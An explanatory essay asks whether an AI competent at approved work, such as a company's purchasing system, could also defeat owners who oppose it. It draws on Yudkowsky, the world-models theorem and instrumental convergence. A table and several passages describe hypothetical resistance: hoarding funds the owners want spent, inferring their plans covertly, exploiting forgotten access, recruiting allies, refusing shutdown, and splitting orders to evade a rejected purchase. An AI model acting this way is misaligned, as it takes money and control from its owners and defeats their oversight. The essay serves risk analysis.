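# Whether an AI that is good at approved tasks could also defeat opposition to harmful ones

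## What does the claim say, and which steps does it need?

Companies and laboratories give artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that used to need a skilled person, such as writing software, running projects and keeping accounts. A system that does this work well must be able to plan, solve problems and often persuade. Some writers on the risks of AI therefore claim that a system that achieves goals people endorse must have skills that would let it achieve goals people resist.

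The claim is one part of a longer argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts' 2024 wiki page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, sets out the full argument in premises: some superhuman systems will pursue goals, those goals will by default be terrible for people, and the systems will be competent enough to achieve them anyway. Grace and her co-authors find the argument suggestive but not conclusive. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known advocates, who says the danger comes from AI "that predicts correctly and steers successfully" rather than from well-intentioned AI that makes mistakes.

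The claim concerns the fate of humanity, but a smaller case is easier to examine. Suppose a company hands its purchasing and finances to an AI system. The system forecasts what the company will need, bargains with suppliers, pays invoices and moves cash between accounts, all better than the staff did. Then the owners decide to spend the reserve on something outside the system's plans, or to replace the system. Could the system keep control of the money against their will?

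### The terms

*Competence* means reliable success at a class of tasks under the conditions in which people normally do them. The purchasing system is competent if the goods arrive and the books balance month after month when suppliers want to sell, the bank carries out its instructions and the owners answer its questions. *Capacity* means what a system could bring about in its actual situation if it tried. *Inclination* means what the system tends to do.

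An *approved goal* is one that the people affected endorse or at least permit, and a *harmful goal* is one they would try to stop if they knew of it. Both definitions depend on what people want, so a goal can be harmful in this sense without being immoral. For example, a system that guarded the reserve against reckless owners would be pursuing a harmful goal. An approved act can also become harmful when people change their minds. If the owners allow a transfer on Monday and forbid it on Tuesday, the system needs the same steps to make it on either day, but the owners would try to stop it only on Tuesday. People can't resist what they don't know about, so a system that hides what it is doing may never have to overcome their resistance.

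An *obstacle* hinders a goal without anyone intending it to, as a late shipment, a missing invoice or an unsolved equation might. *Opposition* consists of people, institutions or machines that try to stop a goal from being reached and change their behaviour in response to its pursuit. For example, owners are opposition if they ring the bank, find that the system has already persuaded it, and go to a judge instead. A supplier who holds out for a higher price falls somewhere between the two, because he resists the price offered but still wants the sale.

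A system can have the capacity to do harm without the inclination, or the inclination without the capacity. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends this separation even for a superintelligence, a system vastly superior to people in intellect. Dung argues that being able to work out what one ought to do, or even to reconsider one's own goals, does not supply a motive for doing so. Some philosophers disagree and expect such a system to reason its way to decent goals. A system might also want the company's money very much and have no hope of keeping it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly ask separately why AI systems might seek power and why they might get it. Great skill is only one of their answers to the second question. Software is also cheap to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous and act together, and people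 might hand power over because the systems are useful.

### A pianist without a piano

Capacity depends on the situation as well as on skill, which is why philosophers of action distinguish *general* from *specific* abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) gives the example of a tennis player. Standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, she has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she cannot serve now, but she keeps the general ability, since she has the training and has served many times. Returning her to a court with a ball and a racquet would restore the specific ability without any change in her skill.

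Everyday speech blurs this distinction. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle 2022) cites J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that a person has the ability, sometimes the opportunity, and sometimes both. Someone who says that the purchasing system "can" steal the reserve may mean any of these. Good performance at approved work is evidence of general ability, but capacity also requires opportunity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that it is a mistake to judge whether Alice, a pianist, can play Bob's favourite piece right now by looking at how she would do in various other circumstances. Likewise, a spotless purchasing record doesn't show what the system could do after the owners have called the bank.

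Kittle adds a second distinction, which may matter more for AI. He imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while music is playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary any heavy metal, Marty any classical music, and Margot any music at all. All four have a general ability, which they keep even when no music is playing, but the range of circumstances in which it works differs between them. The purchasing system might be like Marvin. Its skill may be real and robust across thousands of orders, yet work only where everyone involved wants the order to go through.

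The definition of capacity given above ("what it could bring about if it tried") resembles an old analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the standard counterexamples, including a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She surely had the ability to make it, so one failure is weak evidence against an ability, and capacity is better understood as the share of attempts that would succeed. How large a share is worrying depends on the stakes, and owners who could lose the whole reserve have reason to care about a one-in-ten chance.

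Keith Lehrer gives another counterexample. A man has such a pathological aversion to small red sweets that he cannot choose one, although he would take one if he did choose it. We would ordinarily call him unable to take one. Similarly, developers might train the purchasing system so thoroughly against deceit that it never attempts any. It may then be unable to embezzle in the ordinary sense, but it still has the capacity as defined here if an attempt would succeed. The definition departs from ordinary usage on purpose, because anyone who relies on the aversion is relying on the system's inclinations, not on a lack of capacity.

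Something can also prevent a skill from working without removing it. A crystal glass that would turn to steel just before a blow landed is still fragile, in a sense, though no blow would ever break it. So is a glass stuffed with packing foam. Opposition can act on a skill in much the same way. If the bank freezes the account at the first odd transfer, the system still knows how payments work but can't use that knowledge. Randolph Clarke, whose objection the Encyclopedia quotes, holds that an agent in this position keeps a general capacity but may in an ordinary sense be unable to act, so long as it is not up to the agent whether the obstacle is in place. That condition makes the argument about AI difficult, because a sufficiently persuasive system might have some influence over the bank, while a glass has none over its packing.

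### Four steps

To get from competence at approved goals to the capacity to defeat opposition, the argument needs four steps.

1. The skills transfer. *Transfer* is the use of a skill learned on one class of tasks in another. Someone who can reconcile accounts knows a good deal about how to make false ones look reconciled, and bargaining with suppliers may be practice for talking a bank clerk out of a hold on a payment.
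2. The skills hold up against resistance. The system must still get its way once the owners know what it is doing and respond to each move it makes.
3. The system has the access it needs. *Access* covers the permissions, money, tools, accounts and trust that a system has already or can get. The purchasing system starts well here, since it holds the passwords.
4. Approved work becomes valuable only at a level of skill where opposition would fail. If so, the company cannot solve its problem by buying a weaker system, because a system weak enough to overrule would be too weak to be worth running.

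The first step requires evidence that the system in question has a general ability and not only a skill at its approved tasks. Dung, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, understands intelligence as the ability to attain arbitrary goals, and a system with that ability can attain harmful ones. But a system that does bookkeeping well may be skilled only at bookkeeping, and the definition can't be used to rule that out.

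Kittle's two distinctions separate the second step from the third. Resistance tests how wide a range of circumstances a skill covers, as silence does for the four memorisers. Access is a matter of opportunity, like whether there is a piano in the room. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, calls this kind of opportunity a system's "available affordances", meaning the resources and openings it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Apollo holds that these determine which of its capabilities a system can currently use.

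Access can also be weaker than it looks, since a password works only until someone changes it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe that AI systems act with a high degree of independence yet lack legal personhood. For the company, this suggests that the account belongs to the firm, whoever types the instructions, and that the owners have legal standing with the bank and in court, while the system has none. The system would have to work through a person willing to act for it, or through people who do not know they are doing so.

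The fourth step compares two levels of skill, whereas the others concern one system in one situation. The first level, *u*, is the lowest at which the company would find the system worth running. The second, *d*, is the lowest at which the system could keep the money despite the owners' opposition. The fourth step is that *d* is no higher than *u*. If *d* is higher, a system whose skill falls in the gap between them is useful but too weak to keep the money.

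Neither level is a fixed property of the software. More generous access lowers *d*. Better auditors raise it, and so would AI tools on the owners' side, which is why Grace and her co-authors compare advanced systems with people who have the best available technology rather than with people unaided. *d* also has no value until someone specifies the opponent, because holding out against three owners over a weekend is much easier than holding out against a court for a year. The notation also simplifies by placing all skill on one scale. Dung remarks that an AI might overpower humanity through superiority in some strategically important domains without being a superintelligence, which would put *d* lower than talk of superintelligence suggests. This is also somewhat reassuring, because if a few domains decide the contest, a system could be excellent at purchasing and poor in those domains.

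### Three versions of the claim

People who assert the claim and people who deny it often have different versions in mind. The weak version is only that the skills overlap to some extent. Leicht's example in *AI Is Not A Product* is an advanced system that would make a very helpful tutor for children but could also help dangerous criminals, because both uses draw on its general knowledge and its ability to explain things. This version is hard to dispute, but not much follows from it. For example, anyone who can add could total the proceeds of a fraud, but most of those people could not carry one out.

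The middle version is that a system competent at approved work has enough skill to defeat opposition, given access. It needs the first two steps, with the third as a condition. On this version, the purchasing system is like the pianist in the hotel, who will play if someone brings her a piano. The middle version can be true of a system that is currently quite harmless because nobody has given it access.

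The strong version of the claim is that no useful system is too weak to be harmful. All four steps must hold for every system worth having, so one clear case of a valuable system that people could reliably overrule would refute it. Useful work also requires access, since a purchasing system that cannot pay anyone is little use. For the strong version to hold, the access that makes a system worth running must be enough for it to defeat opposition, or enough for it to get the further access it would need to do so. Advocates of the strong version seldom spell out this requirement.

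The versions call for different precautions. If the strong version holds, every useful system has the capacity to defeat its owners, so testing for that capacity would be pointless. The only defences would be to make sure of the system's inclinations or to do without it. If the strong version fails, limits on capability can also provide some of the protection. Developers can leave certain skills out or stop short of *d*, and owners can require a second signature on large payments. Limits on access do not require anyone to understand what goes on inside the system. Apollo Research lists staged deployment, prompt filtering and effective security among the ways to impose them, and recommends an audit before any change to a system's affordances.

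Such limits reduce the labour a system saves, for example when it must wait for a human signature. They can also lapse, because a gap between *u* and *d* protects the owners only while the system stays within it. If a company upgrades its system every year to improve its bargaining, the system could pass *d* without anyone deciding that it should.

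## Are the skills for good and bad ends the same skills?

### The guard and the thief

In Plato's *Republic* (333e–334b), Socrates argues that whoever is best at guarding a thing is also best at stealing it. Polemarchus has defined justice as helping friends and harming enemies, and has agreed that a just man is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates replies that the boxer best at landing a blow is also best at parrying one, that someone who can ward off a disease can also pass it on unnoticed, and that a good defender of an army can also steal the enemy's plans. So if the just man is good at guarding money, he must also be good at stealing it. Polemarchus cannot accept this and no longer knows what he meant. On a common reading, Plato uses this absurd result to challenge the assumption that justice is a skill.

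For AI, Socrates' examples matter more than his conclusion. They are convincing when guarding something requires knowing how thieves take it. An auditor who catches false invoices must know how people write them, and so could probably write some. But a night watchman who keeps thieves away by staying awake and carrying a torch doesn't need to know how to open a safe. Plato's guard is also already near the money, an advantage Socrates doesn't mention.

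In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates makes a similar point about lying. The person who can most reliably give a false answer to three times seven hundred is the one who knows the true answer, because an ignorant man who wants to lie may say the right number by accident. Socrates goes on to infer that people who do wrong on purpose are better than people who do it by mistake, a conclusion he admits he can't accept. The arithmetic example still holds despite his doubts, since lying reliably does require knowing the truth. But a listener who can multiply would not believe the lie, so being able to lie reliably is not enough to deceive someone.

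In *Metaphysics* Theta (chapter 2), Aristotle argues that powers that work through reason can produce opposite results, while other powers can produce only one. Fire can heat but cannot cool, whereas medicine can produce sickness as well as health, because anyone who knows what health consists in also knows what its absence consists in. He adds that medicine is primarily knowledge of health, and knowledge of sickness only as the absence of health. A power of this kind cannot produce both results at once, so desire or choice must determine which one it produces (chapter 5), an early form of the distinction between capacity and inclination.

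In the same chapter, Aristotle restricts a power to acting under certain conditions, which already exclude external hindrances. In this sense, a doctor can poison a patient when nobody is holding the doctor back. The doctrine therefore supports the claim that skills transfer from approved goals to harmful ones, but it leaves open whether those skills would still work against resistance.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12) Aristotle also describes *cleverness*, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has set. Cleverness is admirable if the aim is noble and mere villainy if it is base. This is close to the modern idea of an intelligence that could serve any goal. But Aristotle only describes the ability and does not show that a good doctor or bookkeeper has it.

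### Red cars and blue cars

In 2022 Yudkowsky restated the idea for software in *AGI Ruin*, a list published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It gives 43 reasons why he expects disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. In item 8 he argues that the best algorithms for problems we want an AI to solve, which are also the easiest for training to find, readily extend to problems we would rather it did not solve. For example, he says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every method of driving red cars also works on blue cars.

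One reason for item 8 is the way modern AI systems are trained. Developers use an automatic process to adjust a system's many numerical settings little by little, keeping the changes that raise its score on practice problems, rather than writing its methods by hand. Suppose a system had one steering routine for red cars and another for blue cars. Each routine would have to improve separately, whereas any improvement to a shared routine would raise the score on every car. Training is therefore likely to reach the shared routine sooner. The same reasoning applies whether or not people approve of the car's destination.

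Developers also have a reason to prefer methods that generalize. Elsewhere in the list, MIRI's Yudkowsky points out that for some tasks, a million failed practice runs would be unacceptable. To do such a task correctly with little or no practice, a system needs methods that work far outside the problems it trained on.

Humans are a common example of how far a general method can reach. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay that restates Yudkowsky's case, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected for skill at either. This is a striking case of transfer, but it is only one case, and to do astrophysics people also needed thousands of years of recorded observations and a way to teach them.

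The other reason behind item 8 is *retargeting*, which means pointing the same problem-solving process at a different goal. A route finder takes a map and a destination, and the procedure that finds the way to the hospital will also find the way to the bank vault. Yudkowsky makes the general point at the start of his list that reasoning from ends to means can serve any end. Retargeting is possible only if the goal can be separated from the method. A tram that runs to the hospital can't be sent to the vault, because the rails fix where it goes.

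Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rated the whole list later that year. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* places item 8 among the items that drew the most agreement. The eight spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind, and some of them rated one-sentence summaries; the summary of item 8 left out the cars. Only one commented on the item, writing "Agree (conditional on #5)". Item 5 is Yudkowsky's claim that building only a weak system would not help, because somebody else would soon build a stronger one. The respondent may have thought that skills need not spread in a narrow system, and that item 8 matters only if narrow systems are not enough. The team was divided on whether they are. One member thought narrow AI could help people to cooperate, and two others regarded managing with fairly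 narrow systems as a problem to work on.

Survey respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and the team concluded that it should have collected separate scores for the statement and its implications. Item 8 seems a likely case. One research direction that the team drew from the exercise was keeping systems to limited domains, which would be a strange thing to investigate if item 8 had persuaded them that skills can't be confined. In a later comment on *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, the person who ran the survey guessed that the ratings still held or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement. They also described the leading language models of the time as "surprisingly non-consequentialist" for their level of capability, meaning that the models planned towards outcomes less than one might have expected.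 If so, training had produced something other than the pure means-end reasoner that Yudkowsky has in mind, though the remark is now a few years old.

### What a competent agent must know

The route finder can serve any destination because it has a map. AI researchers have long disagreed about whether every competent system must have something like a map. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine could act intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without representing the world at all. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world. Anyone who observes such an agent's choices can work out from them how its environment behaves.

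*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called *world models*. In the theorem, the term means only a list of the probabilities that a given action in one situation will lead to another situation, each accurate to within a known error.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two possible actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can reach any state from any other.

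A goal is to reach a given state, or to take a given action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of goals, or a set of alternatives where achieving any one is enough. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "restock the shelf, then pay the invoice, then file the receipt" has depth three.

The theorem allows the agent a *failure rate*, δ, measured against the best that any agent could do. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it at least 48% of the time. The agent must meet this standard for all goals up to some depth *n*. Because the standard is relative, failures that no agent could avoid do not count against the agent.

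Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices alone. They give the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways and note which it chooses. A competent agent chooses the way that is more likely to work, or one nearly as likely, so its choice shows which of two probabilities is larger. With enough of these comparisons, they can work out the probabilities themselves.

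### A supplier who delivers three times in ten

For example, suppose that when stock is low, a supplier called Ash has a 0.3 probability of delivering an order the next day. An experimenter who does not know this probability wants to infer it from the purchasing system's behaviour. She gives the system a goal it can meet in two ways. It can first order from Ash, and then succeed if at most *k* of ten low-stock orders to Ash arrive the next day, or first order from a second supplier, Birch, and then succeed if more than *k* of those ten orders to Ash do. The first order only declares which outcome the system is betting on. Since the system cannot make Ash deliver faster, its best option is to bet on the likelier outcome.

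| *k* | Chance of at most *k* next-day deliveries | Chance of more than *k* | Opening order of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Birch |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Birch |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Ash |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Ash |

As the experimenter raises *k*, a perfect agent switches from Birch to Ash at *k* = 3, so she estimates the probability as three in ten. This is exactly right partly by luck, because any probability from about 0.26 to 0.35 would produce a switch at the same point. A somewhat careless agent with δ = 0.2 gives the same answer, because it may take the worse bet only if that bet has at least 80% of the better one's chance of success, and none of the bets in the table is that close. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at two, three or four, so the experimenter would learn only that the probability is roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

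Longer goals make up for carelessness. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, then Richens and colleagues show that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten orders make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the opening order and two for each trial. For Ash, the error is then at most 0.14 with a perfect agent and 0.20 with δ = 0.5. With a thousand orders, these limits fall to about 0.015 and 0.02. So an agent that does only half as well as the best possible one must still have the probabilities nearly right, if it keeps up that standard over very long goals. The experimenter can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to get the whole model.

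Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then queried them with goals of various depths. For the deepest goals, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely and so did not meet the theorem's standard. However, these agents had learned an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not how often agents of other designs form one.

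One exception matters for narrow systems. An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need to know any of the probabilities. To choose well between Ash and Birch today, it only needs to know which is more likely to deliver. If Birch is worse, it will choose Ash whether Ash delivers three times in ten or nine times in ten. An assistant that answers one-step questions perfectly may therefore contain no map.

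The theorem supports retargeting because a model of an environment can be used for different purposes. As Richens and colleagues point out, someone with an accurate model can work out an effective way to pursue any well-defined objective without further practice. If the purchasing system has an accurate model of how payments, deliveries and approvals follow from one another, that model would help it plan how to divert money as well as how to buy paper.

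The theorem assumes that an agent is competent at all goals up to a certain depth, including harmful ones. But the proof uses only a small family of simple goals, and competence at those is enough to determine the model, so the argument is not circular. This makes the result much more interesting for AI, because approved tasks might include such a family without including anything harmful.

An experimenter's ability to extract a model from a system by patient questioning doesn't show that the system plans with that model. Richens and colleagues claim only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, and make no claim about how the agent uses it or what it knows in any deeper sense. To turn the purchasing system's record into a workable fraud, the system or a person would have to plan with that information.

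### Where the map ends

An agent's competence implies a model of only the things that competence depends on. The goals that reveal Ash's delivery rate are about orders to Ash, so they reveal nothing about what happens when someone forges a director's signature, and a system whose approved work never depends on that need not have learned it. Even in a familiar environment, the theorem allows for an agent that doesn't know about rare events. Suppose the bank blocks one payment in a thousand. On either-or goals like those above, a perfect agent would behave exactly like one that believed the bank never blocks payments, until the goals involved about 700 payments. Such rare events matter a good deal to anyone planning to move money against the owners' wishes.

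Opponents also break several of the assumptions. The probabilities in the theorem never change. Ash does not become slower because the system has bet on his being slow, but owners who discover a diversion change what they do. One could count the owners' knowledge and plans as part of the state, so that the probabilities become fixed again. But the theorem would then require an agent that is already competent across those states, including the ones in which the owners are fighting back, and the argument was meant to establish that the system has that competence.

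The agent in the proof can also go back and try again as many times as necessary if it misses its target state. A real system cannot try again after its owners have switched it off, and it cannot recover a reserve that they have already spent.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes two of the assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always do at least half as well as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds for agents that observe their environment only partly or not at all. Cifuentes explains that this surprising result arises because the proof uses goals in which an agent can do as well as possible by picking its first move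 correctly and then acting at random until it has met the conditions, with no penalty for taking a long time. He suggests that a penalty for delay might make the result false. A system trying to empty an account before a judge freezes it would face such a penalty.

Cifuentes also notes that an agent may not need a model if its goals concern what it observes rather than how things really are. If the owners judge the purchasing system by whether the ledger balances, it can meet their standard without knowing where the money is. People often check approved work this way, by looking at a report or a test result, so a good record on such checks is weaker evidence that a system has a model than one might infer from the theorem.

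Adapting to new surroundings requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that competence at many goals in one environment does not always require this. Suppose that whenever the bank puts a hold on the company's account, the owners ring the bank on the same day. A system that predicts both events can plan well without having learned which causes the other. If the company moves to a bank that ignores phone calls, only a system that had learned that the calls caused the holds could predict that the holds would stop. Opposition often changes the surroundings like this, because the owners can bring in a bank, an auditor or a rule that the system has never encountered.

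### Many tools or one method

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that competence comes mostly from many separate tools and a lot of *content*, meaning detailed knowledge of particular things, rather than from one powerful method. On this view, few big general insights are left to find, and minds improve mainly by adding tools and content. Yudkowsky expected far more from improvements in a system's basic design.

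If Hanson is right, the pair of tasks in item 8 is unrepresentative. Driving red cars and driving blue cars use the same tools and knowledge of roads. Buying paper and keeping money from its owners share some tools, such as reading invoices and writing polite letters, but the second may also require knowing how fraud departments work, how courts grant orders and what makes a bank clerk suspicious. Someone would have to supply this knowledge, or the system would have to learn it. How far its skills transfer would then depend on how many tools the two tasks share, which can't be judged from the general quality of its work.

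Hanson could accept the world-model theorem and what Richens and colleagues conclude from it, so the theorem does not settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favour. The model it concerns is content, a long list of separate facts about what leads to what, which the experimenter recovers one at a time. Only the planning that turns this list into action is general. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a widely competent agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that such agents will be limited to domains where someone can learn such a model.

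His view offers less protection than it may seem to. Separate tools keep harmful skills apart only if developers add the tools separately, and language models do not acquire knowledge that way. Yudkowsky remarks in the list that developers train systems on terabytes of internet text. That text includes explanations of double-entry bookkeeping, but also court reports on embezzlement and advice about getting round a bank's checks. A system might therefore learn content useful for both good and bad ends, even if no general skill connects them. Either man could claim such systems as support, since the training method is simple and general but the amount of content is enormous.

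Yudkowsky's view implies that a system that becomes a much better planner should also become better at fraud, even without practising it. Hanson's view implies that the system should improve at fraud only where its new tools apply, so its harmful skills might lag far behind the rest. Test scores can help to check whether they do. The human example doesn't show which view is right, because people have both a general ability to learn and an enormous amount of inherited content.

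### When colour makes no difference

The car analogy works because paint doesn't affect the engine, the road or the other drivers. Some harmful goals differ just as little from approved ones. The bank handles Tuesday's forbidden transfer the same way it handled Monday's permitted one, unless the owners have contacted it in between. Submitting a small false invoice among thousands of real ones is almost as similar to the approved task, as long as nobody checks the invoice against a delivery. For goals like these, Plato's guard is a fair comparison, and the system's record on approved tasks is good evidence of what it could do.

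The analogy also applies only to a system that can take on a new goal. Old purchasing software that reorders paper whenever the shelf runs low is like the tram, and its perfect record is little evidence of what else it could do. A system that accepts instructions in ordinary language and makes its own plans is much more like the route finder. Developers may have trained it to refuse certain goals, but that training concerns what it is inclined to do rather than what it is able to do.

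The analogy weakens as a harmful goal leads the system away from the situations its work has covered. If keeping the reserve required setting up a company abroad, the purchasing system may know a lot about suppliers but nothing useful about that, and the owners could then learn little from its purchasing record. How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on how quickly the system can learn what it lacks. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently general system to learn it fast, whereas Hanson would expect it to need many more specific tools. The theorem doesn't help here because it concerns what an agent must already know, not how quickly it can learn more.

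A harmful goal is by definition one that people would try to stop. Once the system's owners find out about the goal, the system still needs the skills it used on approved tasks, but its success on thousands of tasks that nobody opposed is poor evidence of how well it would do against opposition.

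## Do approved tasks teach a system to get past whatever stands in its way?

Approved work usually runs into problems, even when nobody opposes it. Suppliers go out of business, files go missing, and the only person who knows a password is away. A system that finishes its work anyway has had a lot of practice at getting past problems, and some writers expect this to help it get past those that people cause on purpose.

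### Useful for almost anything

An *instrumental subgoal* is something, such as money, information or continued operation, that helps with many different final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to pursue several such subgoals unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. He wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually make better outcomes possible.

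Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Continued operation is one example. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it by still running at that time, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

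The tax return also shows what the thesis implies about skill. Someone who has learned to file returns for a bakery can file them for a charity, or for a shop that launders money. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote mainly about what AI systems would be inclined to pursue, but a claim about capacity needs only a narrower premise. If money, information, tools, allies and continued operation help almost any project, then a system that has practised getting them for approved projects has practised something that would serve a harmful one, even if it has only ever sought them on instructions.

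Philosophers still disagree about how far the thesis holds. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it gives us reason to expect catastrophe by default if people create a superintelligence. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly selected basic desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping its present desires. Good purchasing clerks show the first bias when they confirm delivery dates and keep a second supplier in reserve, and the same habits would be just as useful to an embezzler.

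### The same subgoal with and without permission

To see how much of this skill would carry over, suppose the purchasing system is trying to build up the company's reserve at the owners' request. Then suppose the owners have told it to spend the money, and it is trying to keep the reserve anyway.

| Subgoal | When the owners approve | When the owners object | Skill common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
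| Money | Proposes a savings plan and collects discounts for early payment | Holds back money that the owners want to spend | Forecasting cash and handling payments |
| Information | Asks the owners what they intend to buy next year | Works out their plans from records, without asking | Drawing conclusions from incomplete files |
| Tools | Requests access to the bank's software and explains why | Relies on access that the owners have forgotten or cannot easily withdraw | Learning quickly what a tool can do |
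| Allies | Persuades suppliers to accept a new payment schedule | Persuades someone to act for it against the owners | Working out what another party wants |
| Continued operation | Warns the owners that a server is failing and asks for a new one | Keeps running after they have told it to stop | Foreseeing what could interrupt the work |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so the subgoal argument does establish some transfer, but the amount varies a lot. Holding back money is mostly ordinary bookkeeping, whereas foreseeing a shutdown is only a small part of preventing one. A spare server is a good precaution against a broken fan but does little against owners who know about it, since they will switch it off too.

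In every approved case, the system can also simply ask for what it needs. One email from a director can open an account that the system could not have reached on its own in a month. An impressive record of obtaining tools may therefore mostly reflect how readily people hand them over. Once the owners object, asking not only fails but also reveals to them what the system is trying to do.

Approved purchases, even thousands of them, would give the system no practice at concealment or coercion, because it has no reason to hide a purchase that a director ordered or to pressure the owners into something they already want. An observer couldn't judge from them how good it is at either. Approved purchases can give it some help in gaining allies. Bostrom notes that an agent can miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it to keep its side of the bargain, so a good reputation with suppliers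 would be useful to the system for any purpose. But the suppliers trust it as the company's buyer, and many would stop dealing with it if they learned that the company had disowned it.

Approved work includes refusals, and what a system learns from them depends on how its developers score it. Suppose the finance department rejects a purchase request, and the system gets the order through by splitting it into smaller ones that need no approval. Developers who reward every completed order would reward this evasion too. They could instead check how the system handled the rejection and reward it for accepting the decision. The task is the same in both cases, so people cannot tell from its description alone which lesson the system learned.

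### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

The purchasing system mostly faces familiar problems. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues that AI systems would need a broader ability to overcome obstacles. Barnett and Gillen both worked at MIRI but say the views are their own. Most of their report is about the goals AI systems would end up with, but it starts with an argument about what a system must be able to do to carry out large-scale, original science.

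1. People will want AI systems to do scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. By "doing" the work, Barnett and Gillen mean replacing human researchers or speeding them up dramatically. A system that makes research thirty times faster, they reckon, is doing about 97% of it.
2. People can specify such work only by its outcome, because nobody yet knows the steps. A recipe tells a cook what to do at each point, but a request to cure cancer says only what success would look like.
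3. The obstacles are numerous, varied and often unlike any that came before. An experiment may give results that make no sense, or the project may run short of something that was plentiful a month earlier.
4. No system could store a ready-made answer to every possible obstacle. Working out all the answers in advance would take far more computing than working out each one when it is needed, and stored answers fail when a new kind of obstacle turns up.
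5. A system that succeeds must therefore keep track of the outcome and find new ways to reach it as obstacles appear. Barnett and Gillen call such a system approximately consequentialist.

Barnett and Gillen add that the system will have to learn things it didn't know at the start. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, because no existing technique could do their calculations. A human supervisor could decide what an AI scientist should learn next, but would first have to understand the problem and notice what the system lacked, which would slow the research to roughly human speed. They therefore expect the system to direct its own learning. If they are right, a test of its skills at the start of a project could be badly out of date by the end.

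The five premises are plausible for science on this scale. A research system that stopped at the first unexpected result would not cure any disease. The argument that such a system could also defeat opposition requires generalizing from obstacles it has overcome to ones it has not yet met. Barnett and Gillen say that if a system has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal, it can probably overcome another in roughly the same class, but it is hard to decide which obstacles belong to the same class.

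A failed experiment and a contaminated sample plausibly belong to the same class of obstacle, but it is much less clear that a failed experiment and a hostile government do. Barnett and Gillen themselves give the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. They also mention opponents as a source of new obstacles, and observe that an opponent looks for the strategies a system has least experience with. That is a reason to expect opposition to fall outside the familiar class of obstacles more often than other troubles do.

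The argument also leaves out a great deal of valuable work. In a footnote, Barnett and Gillen say that AI systems can easily be both safe and capable of economically useful tasks that lack these features, such as writing relatively simple code. They deny only that such systems could speed up research dramatically. A company that wants AI only to get its invoices paid on time can therefore accept all five premises and conclude that they don't apply to its system.

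### Long tasks and stubborn steering

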